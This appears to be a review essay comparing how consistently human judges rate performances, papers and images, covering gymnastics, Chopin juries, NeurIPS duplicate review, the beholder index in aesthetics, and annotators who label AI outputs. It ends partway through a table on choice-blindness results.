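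Comparisons of generated images could follow either pattern. Annotators who look for faults such as extra fingers work somewhat like gymnastics judges. When neither image has a visible fault, they have nothing to count and must choose as dressage judges do.

### National bias

In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) compared the marks judges gave compatriots with the panel median, after allowing for each judge's usual strictness. In men's artistic gymnastics, judges gave compatriots an average bonus of 0.43 standard deviations of the usual judging error. For the top eight finalists, the bonus was 0.68 standard deviations, or between 0.06 and 0.15 points. The bias was smaller in women's artistic gymnastics, at 0.28 standard deviations overall and 0.55 for top finalists, and there was no clear bias in acrobatics or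 trampoline. Judges did not mark down their compatriots' closest rivals. *Bias of Judging in Men's Artistic Gymnastics at the European Championship 2011* (2012) also reports national bias, mostly within 0.1 points but sometimes above 0.2.

Panels discard extreme marks before averaging, which limits the effect of biased marks. Even so, when Heiniger and Mercier removed compatriots' marks from the finals that combine all apparatuses, the ranking changed in 42% of them, and the podium changed in one. Bias doesn't explain all of these changes, since removing any judge's marks would alter some close rankings.

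Showing judges the same routine twice would not have revealed this bias, because a judge who always adds a tenth of a point for compatriots is consistent. Comparing scores from judges of different nationalities reveals it, provided that the rest of the panel doesn't share the bias.

### Music juries

In 1960, the 28 jurors of the International Chopin Piano Competition marked 77 pianists from 0 to 25 for their performance of a polonaise. Manturzewska reports in *The reliability of evaluation musical performance by music experts* that the average correlation between two jurors' marks was 0.596. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.61.

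Individual marks varied widely. One juror's marks averaged 10 across the whole field, and another's averaged 21. Pianists in the top quarter received marks from 4 to 25, and those in the bottom quarter received marks from 0 to 22. Converting marks to ranks, which removes differences in strictness, narrowed these ranges only slightly. But the jurors clearly separated the extremes, all giving the first-place pianist at least 18 and the 72nd-place pianist at most 16.

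The correlation of 0.596 between jurors' marks means that they shared about 60% of the variance, ignoring differences in how strictly they marked, because a correlation between two parallel measurements is already a reliability coefficient and does not need to be squared. Manturzewska concludes that common criteria account for only about a third of the variance, which is roughly the square of 0.596. The square is the proportion of the variance in one juror's marks that another juror's marks can predict.

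With 28 jurors, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average mark a reliability of 0.98. This is probably too high for a jury with different members. Manturzewska found clusters of jurors who gave similar marks, partly along national lines, so their departures from the average were not independent. The contestants also varied widely in ability, which raised the correlations between jurors.

Marks varied less for the best pianists here too. The standard deviation was 2.4 points for the pianist in first place, 3.5 for the one in 34th and 3.2 for the one in 65th. Unlike in gymnastics, the scale's upper limit may explain this, because the winner's average of 21.5 was only about 1.5 standard deviations below the maximum.

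Manturzewska also tested whether experts were consistent with themselves by playing them seven recordings of the Polonaise-Fantaisie, two of which were repeats. The Polish Press Agency article *Chopin 2025* says that the experts failed to recognize the repeats and marked them differently depending on what came before, but it doesn't say how much the marks differed.

Generalizability theory provides a way to separate these influences. It extends test theory from a single error term to several sources of variation. If judges hear every performer on several occasions, the variance of the marks splits into seven parts:

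var(mark) = performer + judge + occasion + performer×judge + performer×occasion + judge×occasion + remainder

The performer part comes from real differences between performers, and the judge part from differences in strictness. The performer×judge part is private taste. A performer who plays better on some days adds to performer×occasion, and a judge who is stricter on some days adds to judge×occasion. The remainder includes momentary errors. When a jury hears each pianist once, private taste and momentary error merge into a single figure. The reliability of a ranking by n judges on that occasion is then

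performer / (performer + (performer×judge + remainder) / n)

This is the generalizability coefficient. Adding judge / n to the denominator gives the dependability coefficient, which matters when performers need a fixed mark to pass or when they face different judges.

Passarotto, Altenmüller and Müllensiefen (2023), in *Music Performance Assessment*, used these coefficients to work out how many evaluators a reliable average needs. Laypeople's average ratings were about as reliable as experts', but only with more raters. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.786. If both averages had a reliability of 0.9, the correlation without rating error would be 0.786 / 0.9 = 0.87. Experts and laypeople would then mostly agree about quality, with some difference that rating error doesn't explain. The musicians' ratings of their own performances were almost unrelated to anyone else's.

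Judgments of music, like those of wine, depend on the occasion. Parncutt (2018), in *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, describes a study by Flôres and Ginsburgh of 21 violin and piano competitions in Belgium with 252 performers. Musicians who played near the end were more likely to win than those who played near the start. Unless stronger musicians tended to get later slots, the jurors were responding to something other than the playing. They may have come to like the pieces more with each hearing, or lowered their expectations over the week.

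The Chopin Competition now limits the influence of unusual marks by moving outlying ones to within three points of the jurors' average in the first stage, and within two points in later stages (Chopin Competition, 2025, *19th Chopin Competition – judges' scores*). If the average in a later stage is 18.5, a 23 becomes 20.5. This restrains jurors who are trying to manipulate the result, but also those with sincere and unusual tastes. Calculating agreement from the corrected marks would overestimate it, but the competition also publishes the original marks, which can be used instead.

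### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested whether two separate panels would reach the same decision on the same paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the organizers randomly split the reviewers into two groups and sent about 10% of submissions to both. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 test, in which the organizers again duplicated 10% of papers but divided the assigned reviewers separately for each paper. The organizers did not tell the committees about the 2021 experiment.

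| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not match | 49% | 51% |

Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have differed for 35% to 39% of papers. In the 2021 figures, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews count as agreements. Excluding them raises the share of decisions that differed from 23.0% to 26.6%. But many disagreements were close. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated neighboring decisions as consistent if a committee had marked the paper as borderline, the original 23.0% fell to 16.0%.

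The committees agreed least about the papers they most admired. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common. Some of this disagreement is expected when so few papers are chosen. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If scores were normally distributed and each committee had simply accepted the highest-scoring papers, about half of the papers accepted by one would also have been accepted by the other, which matches the actual result. For the top 3%, the share chosen for special presentations, the expected overlap would have been about a quarter, but the actual overlap was about a ninth. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that these choices depended on more subjective considerations, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which would make conference review more like judging dressage than gymnastics.

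Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of about 6,000 review scores from 2014 into components, much as generalizability theory does. Reviewers' shared opinion of the paper contributed 1.28, differences in their strictness 0.24, and the remainder 1.27. They describe the remainder as subjective opinion, but it also includes reviewers' mistakes, such as misreading a proof.

On these figures, two reviewers' scores should correlate at 1.28 / 2.55 = 0.50, once corrected for strictness. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 that they found between the two committees. But the 0.55 is for averages of at least three reviewers, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.75 for averages of three. The standard error is 0.065, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and may have moved toward one another's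 scores, which the calculation would count as shared opinion of the paper. Agreement within a wine panel can similarly come from tasting in the same order.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that no later conference has repeated the experiment. Huang instead used 134,912 public reviews to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. When he checked the method on NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement, significantly below the 26.6% measured in the experiment. Adding randomness to the final decision raised the estimate to 25.7%. Reviews from a single committee evidently don't capture everything that would change with a new committee.

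*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports agreement that can be compared directly with agreement on preference pairs. It paired papers from the same conference, across 46 conferences, and checked whether the scores from two separate sets of reviewers favored the same paper. The two sets agreed 61.0% of the time. Different people had scored the two papers in each pair, so differences in strictness lowered the figure, which wouldn't happen if one person compared both papers.

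For normally distributed scores, a correlation can be converted into this form:

agreement on a pair = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

| Judges | Correlation between two judges | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wine judges, California State Fair, 2019 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 60% to 75% |
| Chopin Competition jurors, 1960 | 0.60 | 70% |
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2021 | about 0.31 | about 60% |

The NeurIPS correlation comes from applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to the 0.575 correlation between the committees' average scores before discussion, assuming each average came from three reviewers. The result nearly matches the 61.0% from other data. The table doesn't rank the fields by judges' skill, because the 77 pianists may have differed from one another far more than the papers or wines did.

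Committees that agree on a decision may still have different reasons for it. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the two sets of public reviews for accepted papers in the 2021 experiment. Only one in eight claims in one committee's reviews had an exact match in the other's, and a third had a match at some level of detail.

### What rules and training buy

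Gymnastics judges' standard deviation of 0.09 on a scale of 10 isn't comparable with the 2.4 on a scale of 25 for pianists, because top gymnasts' marks are also much closer together. The difference therefore can't simply be credited to gymnastics' detailed rules and trained judges. Comparisons within a sport are safer. Dressage also has guidelines and trained judges, but they still disagree most about excellent performances, so guidelines and training aren't enough to make judging consistent. Selecting judges by reputation isn't enough either. In artistic gymnastics, the federation's hand-picked reference judges were no more accurate than the ordinary panel.

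Training probably helps. Women who judged artistic gymnastics were about 15% more accurate than men, who receive less training and have to learn six apparatuses instead of four. The gap was smaller in trampoline, where both have the same training and tasks, but it didn't disappear, so training can't be the whole explanation. Mercier and Heiniger suggest that there are more good candidates for judging among women because more women than men are gymnasts.

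Mercier and Heiniger were surprised to find that artistry marks in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics behaved almost exactly like execution marks, with smaller judging errors for better performances. Judges in these sports may really agree about artistry, or the rules may have turned it into another list of deductions. Either would make judges' marks agree, so agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

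Parncutt argues that music juries face a trade-off between reliability and validity, which is whether a test measures what it should. Jurors who score a fixed list of features will agree more, but the list may leave out what makes a performance exceptional. There is no standard list. *Solo music performance assessment criteria* (Moura, Dias and colleagues, 2024) reports 26 assessment systems in 20 publications, with between two and twelve main categories. Only one system included the difficulty of the music. The trade-off isn't a general law, because adding more jurors raises reliability without narrowing what they listen for. A very unreliable jury also can't be valid, because the correlation between its marks and any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability.

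Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees accepted the papers with the most references, their decisions would match perfectly but be wrong. Shared prejudice also makes judges agree more without making them more accurate. Parncutt describes an experiment in which Elliott combined the same soundtrack with videos of different musicians, and black and female players received lower ratings on average. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some inconsistency is useful because it stops a conference from rejecting the same kind of good paper every time.

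Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers identified poor papers well but struggled to identify good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, however, and accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation.

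The instructions for annotators of generated images and text are also a kind of rulebook. The annotators of Multimodal RewardBench disagreed less often once they had narrower instructions. They may have become better at recognizing what people prefer, or they may only have applied the same instructions. To find out, one could ask people who had never read the instructions to judge the same pairs.

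## Laboratory studies of repeated and shared taste

Laboratory researchers can ask people to rate the same pictures or recordings twice, which lets them separate private taste from error in a way that a gymnastics panel or a music jury can't.

### The beholder index

Psychologists who study faces had long given the impression that people largely share their standards of attractiveness. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, objected that they had misread Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement between individuals. He proposed a design that later studies have copied. Every judge rates every item in two sessions, and the variance of the ratings splits into parts, much like the marks of a music jury:

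var(rating) = item + judge + judge×item + session effects + error

The item part measures shared taste, so it is large when nearly everyone prefers the same items. The judge×item part measures private taste, and the judge part reflects differences in strictness. Session effects are usually small.

Hönekopp's beholder index is the share of the stable variance that comes from private taste. It has two versions because the judge part is ambiguous. Someone who rates every picture two points below average may only be using the scale differently, or may really enjoy pictures less. The first version leaves the judge part out, and the second counts it as private taste:

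first index = judge×item / (judge×item + item)

second index = (judge×item + judge) / (judge×item + item + judge)

Suppose Ana and Ben rate three pictures on a nine-point scale and give exactly the same ratings a week later.

| | Lighthouse | Harbor | Forest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |

Ana's ratings average 1 point above the overall mean of 4, and the lighthouse averages 1.5 points above it. Without private taste, she would give the lighthouse 4 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5. She gives it 7, which is 0.5 higher. Her differences for the other two pictures are 0.5 and −1, and Ben's are the same as hers with the signs reversed. The squares of all six differences add up to 3. Only two of the six can vary independently, so the judge×item variance is 3/2 = 1.5.

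The three picture averages have a variance of 1.75. Because each is an average over two people, this figure includes half of the judge×item variance, which is 0.75. Subtracting that half leaves 1.0 for the item part. The same correction reduces the variance of the two judges' averages from 2 to 1.5. The first index is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, and the second is 3.0/4.0 = 0.75.

Suppose instead that each number in the table is the average of two ratings, one from each session, that differ by two points, such as 6 and 8, with no consistent rise or fall between sessions. A single rating then has an error variance of 2, and an average of two ratings has an error variance of 1. Subtracting 1 from the judge×item part leaves 0.5, and the first index falls to 0.33. With a single session, researchers could not tell how much of the apparent private taste was error.

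The same parts determine the correlations. If session effects are ignored, the correlation between two judges is the item part divided by the sum of the item, judge×item and error parts. The correlation between one judge's two sessions has the same denominator, but its numerator is the sum of the item and judge×item parts. Dividing the correlation between judges by the retest correlation therefore gives the proportion of stable taste that is shared, and subtracting this proportion from 1 gives the first index.

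### Faces and paintings

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied this design to abstract art and faces. Ninety-five women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then returned a week later to rate them again. In each session they saw all the pictures briefly before rating them, so they could decide how to use the scale. The table shows the results for participants who rated according to their own taste, leaving out the small session effects.

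| Part of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Judge×item (private taste) | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Judge | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Error | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| First beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Second beholder index | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Participants were nearly as consistent with themselves about paintings as about faces, with average retest correlations of 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces. But the correlation between two participants' ratings was only about 0.20 for paintings, compared with 0.48 to 0.58 for faces. Error made up only about a quarter of the variance in the ratings of paintings, setting aside differences in how high each participant rated overall, so the low agreement does not mean that the ratings were mostly noise.

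Leder and colleagues asked the rest of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate how much people in general would like each picture. The first index fell from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces and from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings. Agreement about paintings hardly changed, so participants seem to have had different ideas of what other people like. Asking annotators to judge for the public may therefore do little to make them agree.

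Asking people what others like, instead of what they like themselves, may also change their ratings. The average ratings from the two groups correlated at 0.98 for faces but 0.64 for paintings. Measurement error explains little of the lower correlation for paintings, because the averages for paintings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92. For abstract art, what people think others like evidently differs from what people like on average.

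How much of a judgment is shared rather than private also depends on the trait being judged. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, students largely agreed on how masculine or feminine faces looked, but not on how dominant they looked. Agreement on attractiveness was in between. For attractiveness, different students' ratings correlated at about 0.61 and a student's own two sets of ratings at 0.78, and the first beholder index was 0.31.

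Hönekopp's first experiment gave a higher index for attractiveness, 0.49. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the choice of faces may explain the difference. Their faces ranged from about 20 to 70 years old, while Hönekopp's were all between 16 and 37, and students would mostly agree that the older faces were less attractive. If the faces in the Vienna study had varied half as much in shared appeal, with everything else unchanged, the first index would have risen from 0.36 to 0.53. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that varied widely in appeal, to avoid overestimating private taste. Preference pairs are more like Hönekopp's narrower range of faces, because both outputs respond to the same prompt. Private taste may therefore matter more in choosing between them than these studies suggest.

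### Voices and films

People are less consistent about voices. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) played 330 short recordings to 62 listeners in Frankfurt, in two sessions no more than 14 days apart. The recordings were of 22 trained Brazilian singers, who each sang three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke the words as if to adults and as if to an infant. Each listener's ratings in the two sessions correlated at 0.49 on average, ranging from −0.13 to 0.78 across listeners.

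In the table below, agreement with the group is the correlation between one listener's ratings and the average of everyone else's.

| Style | Agreement with the group | First index | Second index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to an infant | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Lullaby | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Opera | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Pop | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Speech to adults | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Private taste made up 59% to 75% of the stable variance on the first index. The second index is much higher because some listeners gave higher ratings overall than others. Those differences don't affect preference pairs, so the first index is more relevant to them.

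Researchers usually give no confidence intervals for these indices. *Warm, lively, rough?* (2020), a study of artworks, explains that variance components are usually not normally distributed, so an approximate standard error would be misleading. A difference as small as that between 0.59 and 0.61 could be due to chance. The gap between pop and the other two singing styles is better supported, because listeners' agreement with the group also differed significantly.

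Even careful listeners could have produced the low retest correlation, because many of the recordings must have been hard to tell apart in quality. The singers all had classical training and performed the same melodies, and Bruder and colleagues equalized the loudness. Listeners with more musical experience agreed more with the group about singing, but not about speech, perhaps because they had learned common standards for singing.

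Film adds another difficulty because a viewer's enjoyment can change before the film ends. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, showed 50 people 30-second clips of dance and landscapes, then repeated the clips after a break of about 15 minutes. Half of the viewers used a dial to rate their enjoyment continuously during both showings. Their ratings from the two showings correlated at 0.65 for dance and 0.69 for landscapes. These correlations may be somewhat too high because each dial reading tends to be close to the one before it.

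Viewers also gave each clip an overall rating. Private taste explained more of the stable variance in these ratings than shared taste did, and agreement with the group ranged from 0.31 to 0.54. At some moments, one viewer's enjoyment rose while another's fell. Two annotators who prefer the same video may therefore have enjoyed different parts of it.

### Which images people agree about

Vessel and colleagues had earlier measured agreement with the group for several types of still image. Bruder and colleagues recalculated the figures from the published data.

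| Images | Agreement with the group | Implied correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Building interiors | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The last column is the square of the middle one. The average of a large group is close to the true shared score, so the square-root bound applies, and a person's correlation with the average is about the square root of their correlation with another person. The voice study can be used to check this. For speech to adults, squaring the agreement with the group gives 0.13, and Kendall's W, which is close to the average rank correlation between pairs of people in a large group, was 0.14.

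Agreement of 0.31 with the group implies a correlation of 0.10 between two people, so one person's rating of an artwork barely predicts another's.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone in similar ways, while responses to art and architecture depend more on what each person has seen and learned. The evidence from other media is mixed. Isik and Vessel found less agreement about landscape films than Vessel and colleagues had found about landscape photographs. Bruder and colleagues expected more agreement about lullabies than about opera, but found about the same amount. Half of their listeners liked opera, so they may have shared standards for judging it. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026) fits the suggestion better. Its models used visual features to predict how beautiful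 viewers found a film from moment to moment. Predictions from one viewer to another were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, an artistic film, than for *Home*, a nature film.

### Reliable averages and unreliable individuals

Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, collected beauty ratings for 900 varied photographs from 757 people in the United States. When they repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, while the average correlation between two individuals was 0.40.

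The Spearman-Brown formula shows that these figures are compatible. Each photograph had between 104 and 368 ratings, so each half had 52 to 184 raters. With a correlation of 0.40 between individuals, the average rating of 52 people has a reliability of 20.8/21.4 = 0.97, and that of 184 people has a reliability of 0.99. The figure of 0.976 therefore means that another large group from the same population would give nearly the same averages.

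The same contrast between averages and individuals appears in much smaller groups. In *How Aesthetic and Economic Factors Affect Consumers' Purchasing Decisions* (2026), nine people judged whether each of 480 artworks was beautiful or ugly. Reliability was 0.36 for one person's judgments and 0.84 for the average of all nine. The researchers then kept only the 96 artworks most often called beautiful and the 96 least often called beautiful, which is a form of consensus filtering.

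Even a very reliable average depends on who is in the group. In Brielmann and Pelli's data, men's and women's averages correlated at 0.94, but women rated 12 of the 14 pictures of nude couples more than a point higher than men did. A group with a different proportion of women would give those pictures a different average, whatever its size.

Brielmann and Pelli conclude that beauty is more personal than universal. They had 59 more people rate 45 photographs twice in one sitting. The squared correlation averaged 0.77 between a person's two sets of ratings and 0.19 between different people in the main study. They therefore attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to error.

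Squaring the correlations understates shared taste. As with the Chopin jurors, the correlation between two parallel measurements is itself the share of variance they have in common. Without squaring, shared taste accounts for about 40% of the variance, private taste for at most 48% and error for at least 12%. Private taste then makes up about half of the stable variance instead of three quarters. Brielmann and Pelli also found that a photograph's average rating alone predicts 36% of the variance in individual ratings, which supports the higher figure for shared taste.

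*Facial attractiveness*, a review of research on faces, may have the same problem. It attributes about 25% of the variance to shared taste, 25% to private taste and 50% to variation within judges. Squaring a correlation of 0.50 between judges and a retest correlation of 0.71 would give these shares. If they were calculated that way, the unsquared correlations would give 50%, 21% and 29%.

### What twins have in common

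Comparing twins is another way to check that private taste is real, because two people's random errors don't match. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed image ratings from two samples of Australian twins (1,547 and 1,231 people). Averaged over abstract images, scenes and faces, the correlation between two people's ratings in the larger sample was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age.

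Some stable preferences must run in families, because random error can't explain why twins agree more than unrelated people do. But the correlation between identical twins was only 0.10 higher than between unrelated people, even though identical twins share nearly all their genes and usually a childhood home. Much of private taste therefore probably comes from experiences that even twins don't share.

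Bignardi and colleagues also measured how typical each person's taste was by comparing their ratings with the average of everyone outside their family. Genetic differences explained 36% of the variation in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. For abstract images, they found no genetic influence, but the environment twins share explained 29%. Twins who both have unusual taste can still like different pictures, so similar typicality doesn't imply similar preferences.

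The correlations in this study are probably higher than they would be among the general public, because Bignardi and colleagues excluded people whose retest correlation was below 0.5, a cutoff slightly above the average of 0.49 in the voice study. They also excluded people who gave every image the same rating. The two exclusions left 649 of 773 complete pairs of twins in the analysis of abstract images.

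Excluding people in this way also removes some reliable judges. The retest correlation for abstract images was based on only 15 repeated pictures, so someone whose true correlation is 0.7 would fall below 0.5 about one time in seven. Companies that screen annotators with a few repeated questions also risk rejecting reliable ones.

### Memory, similar pictures and scale use

Retest correlations overestimate consistency if people remember their earlier ratings and repeat them. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) tried to remove this effect. They gave each of 75 varied photographs a short personal name, such as Rose or Fred, and 50 people rated the photographs for beauty on a seven-point scale. The participants later rated the photographs again and, in a separate block, tried to rate them from the names alone.

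Pombo and colleagues treated a repeated rating as a combination of two sources of information: a memory and a fresh look at the picture. If people combine them as efficiently as possible, their precisions add up, where precision is 1 divided by the variance:

1/variance(repeat) = 1/variance(memory) + 1/variance(fresh look)

The difference between the first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points. With only the name as a guide, it was 2.23 points after a correction for guessing. Removing the contribution of memory gives a fresh look a precision of 1/0.91² − 1/2.23², or about 1.0, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.00 point. Both ratings contribute to the difference, so the error in a single rating is 1.00/√2, or about 0.7 points. The effect of memory grew as the number of pictures fell.

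| Pictures in the set | SD of the difference between ratings | SD after removing memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Memory may matter more than Pombo and colleagues suggest. They consider its effect negligible with nine or more pictures, but with 75 pictures, removing memory raises the standard deviation by 10% and the variance by about 20%. An arbitrary name is also a poor reminder of a picture, and ratings from names alone had almost no relation to the original ratings. People could remember much more when they see the picture itself.

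Larger sets also meant more time between the two ratings, so memory may not be the only reason for the pattern in the table. A longer interval lets memories fade, but it also gives people time to change their minds, and those changes count as error. Comparing studies doesn't settle which effect is larger. Retest correlations for attractiveness were 0.78 within one sitting in Kramer and colleagues' study and 0.80 after a week in Leder and colleagues', but the studies used different faces and judges. Kramer and colleagues also found that students were more consistent about celebrities they recognized, perhaps because they already had an opinion of them.

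People rated similar pictures less consistently than varied ones. Pombo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 75 photographs of sunsets, and again with 75 photographs of one model in the same outfit. When the pictures appeared in a new order the second time, the differences between first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.90 for the varied photographs, 1.31 for the sunsets and 1.20 for the fashion photographs. The calculations for wine assumed that a judge's errors stay the same size as the items become more alike. Here the errors seem to have grown, although participants may also have stretched the scale to fit a narrower range of pictures. Either way, retest results for varied photographs probably overestimate how consistently annotators choose between two similar images.

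Participants also rated sunsets and fashion photographs slightly higher if they had given the previous picture a high rating, but there was no clear effect for the varied photographs. If both sessions use the same order, the previous picture has a similar influence each time, which can make people look more consistent than they are. For the fashion photographs, the standard deviation of the differences was 1.13 with the same order and 1.20 with a new one.

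Repetition can also change how much people like something. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026), ratings tend to decline when people judge the same thing repeatedly, but people may come to like something more after merely seeing it several times. In Pombo and colleagues' experiments, ratings of sunsets fell by about 0.2 points in later blocks, while ratings of the fashion photographs rose by about 0.1. A shift that affects all pictures equally leaves the retest correlation unchanged, but the correlation can fall if people tire of some pictures faster than others.

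Scale use affects the beholder index even in its first version. If one person rates three pictures 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 4 and 6, their ratings correlate perfectly and they would always choose the same picture from a pair. But the analysis counts the second person's wider range as private taste. This may be why Kramer and colleagues' index for dominance was 0.55, although the correlations of 0.37 between students and 0.62 between a student's two sets of ratings imply only 0.40.

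## Experiments on the people who label AI output

Researchers who study AI output rarely ask the same person to label the same item twice. They usually report how well annotators agree with one another. These figures don't show how reliable any one person's judgments are, as Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*. The few studies that repeat the task are small.

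### Labeling the same output again

One of these studies, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), describes models that predict how well an image portrays a community the way its members want. One person from a Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments rated generated images from 1 to 5 on the organization's behalf, after months of consulting its members. Six months later, the same person rated some of the images again. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54. This version of kappa squares each difference, so a one-level difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-level one. Most differences were of one level.

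The researchers looked at images whose ratings had changed and concluded that the annotator's standards had shifted. The second time, the annotator marked some images down for faults missed the first time, such as a blindfold or a wrongly used cane. The researchers think practice had made the annotator more critical. The second batch was also smaller, so the annotator may have paid more attention to each image.

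Ordinary error could explain those examples about as well as shifting standards. In test theory, overlooking a blindfold is an error, whatever the annotator learned later. If the annotator had become stricter in general, the second ratings should have been clearly lower, but the researchers describe the two distributions as broadly similar.

Because the study tested only one annotator, it shows that even a well-prepared person's ratings can change over six months, but not how much annotators' ratings usually change. In the voice study, listeners' retest correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.78, so a test of one listener could have found almost no consistency or fairly high consistency. In the single-annotator study, the researchers chose three image generators because they differed in quality. Choices between two outputs of similar quality would probably be less repeatable.

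In a task closer to labeling preference pairs, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two AI answers and said whether one was much better or slightly better, or whether the two were about the same. Ten of them repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 (68.0%). They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference had been slight (58.6%) and in 34 of the other 46 (74%).

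If each choice is independent, a person who picks the same answer 80% of the time would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The participants may have been more consistent than that, because a change from a slight preference to "about the same" counts as a mismatch. The repeat rate for slight preferences has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to establish that these preferences are more repeatable than coin tosses. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

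For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three of the pairs again, at least twelve items later and with the two answers swapped left to right. The overall rating was identical in 16 of 24 cases and never changed by more than one point. When two annotators rated the same pair, their ratings differed by more than one point 22% of the time. If repeat ratings had differed that often, the chance of seeing no such change in 24 cases would be well under 1%. The annotators were therefore more consistent with themselves than with one another, although some may have remembered their first rating. They were also judging similarity, which probably depends less on taste than quality does.

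Inconsistent annotators may also affect which label wins a majority. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would flip some close verdicts. But they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so removing these annotators changed whose views counted as well as the amount of noise.

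### Secretly swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each chose the better of two AI answers 20 times. After half of these choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked for reasons. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%). Eleven people accounted for all 18 detections.

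Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. Wu adapted the method from a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. According to Wu, participants noticed 13% of those swaps at the time. The newer experiment had only 200 swaps, so the difference between 9% and 13% could easily be due to chance. Wu also cites experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. People may notice more changes when an answer expresses something they already believed, which a choice between two unfamiliar AI outputs seldom does.

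Participants never saw the two answers side by side again, so they had no chance to choose differently, and the result does not show that 91% of the preferences were unstable. A person may forget which answer they picked but pick it again when shown both, or remember their choice and change their mind. The swap also changed no labels, because it came after participants had chosen, and ordinary annotation work involves no such swap.

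Participants' written reasons show that many hadn't simply accepted the swapped answer. Wu sorted the reasons with language models and then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
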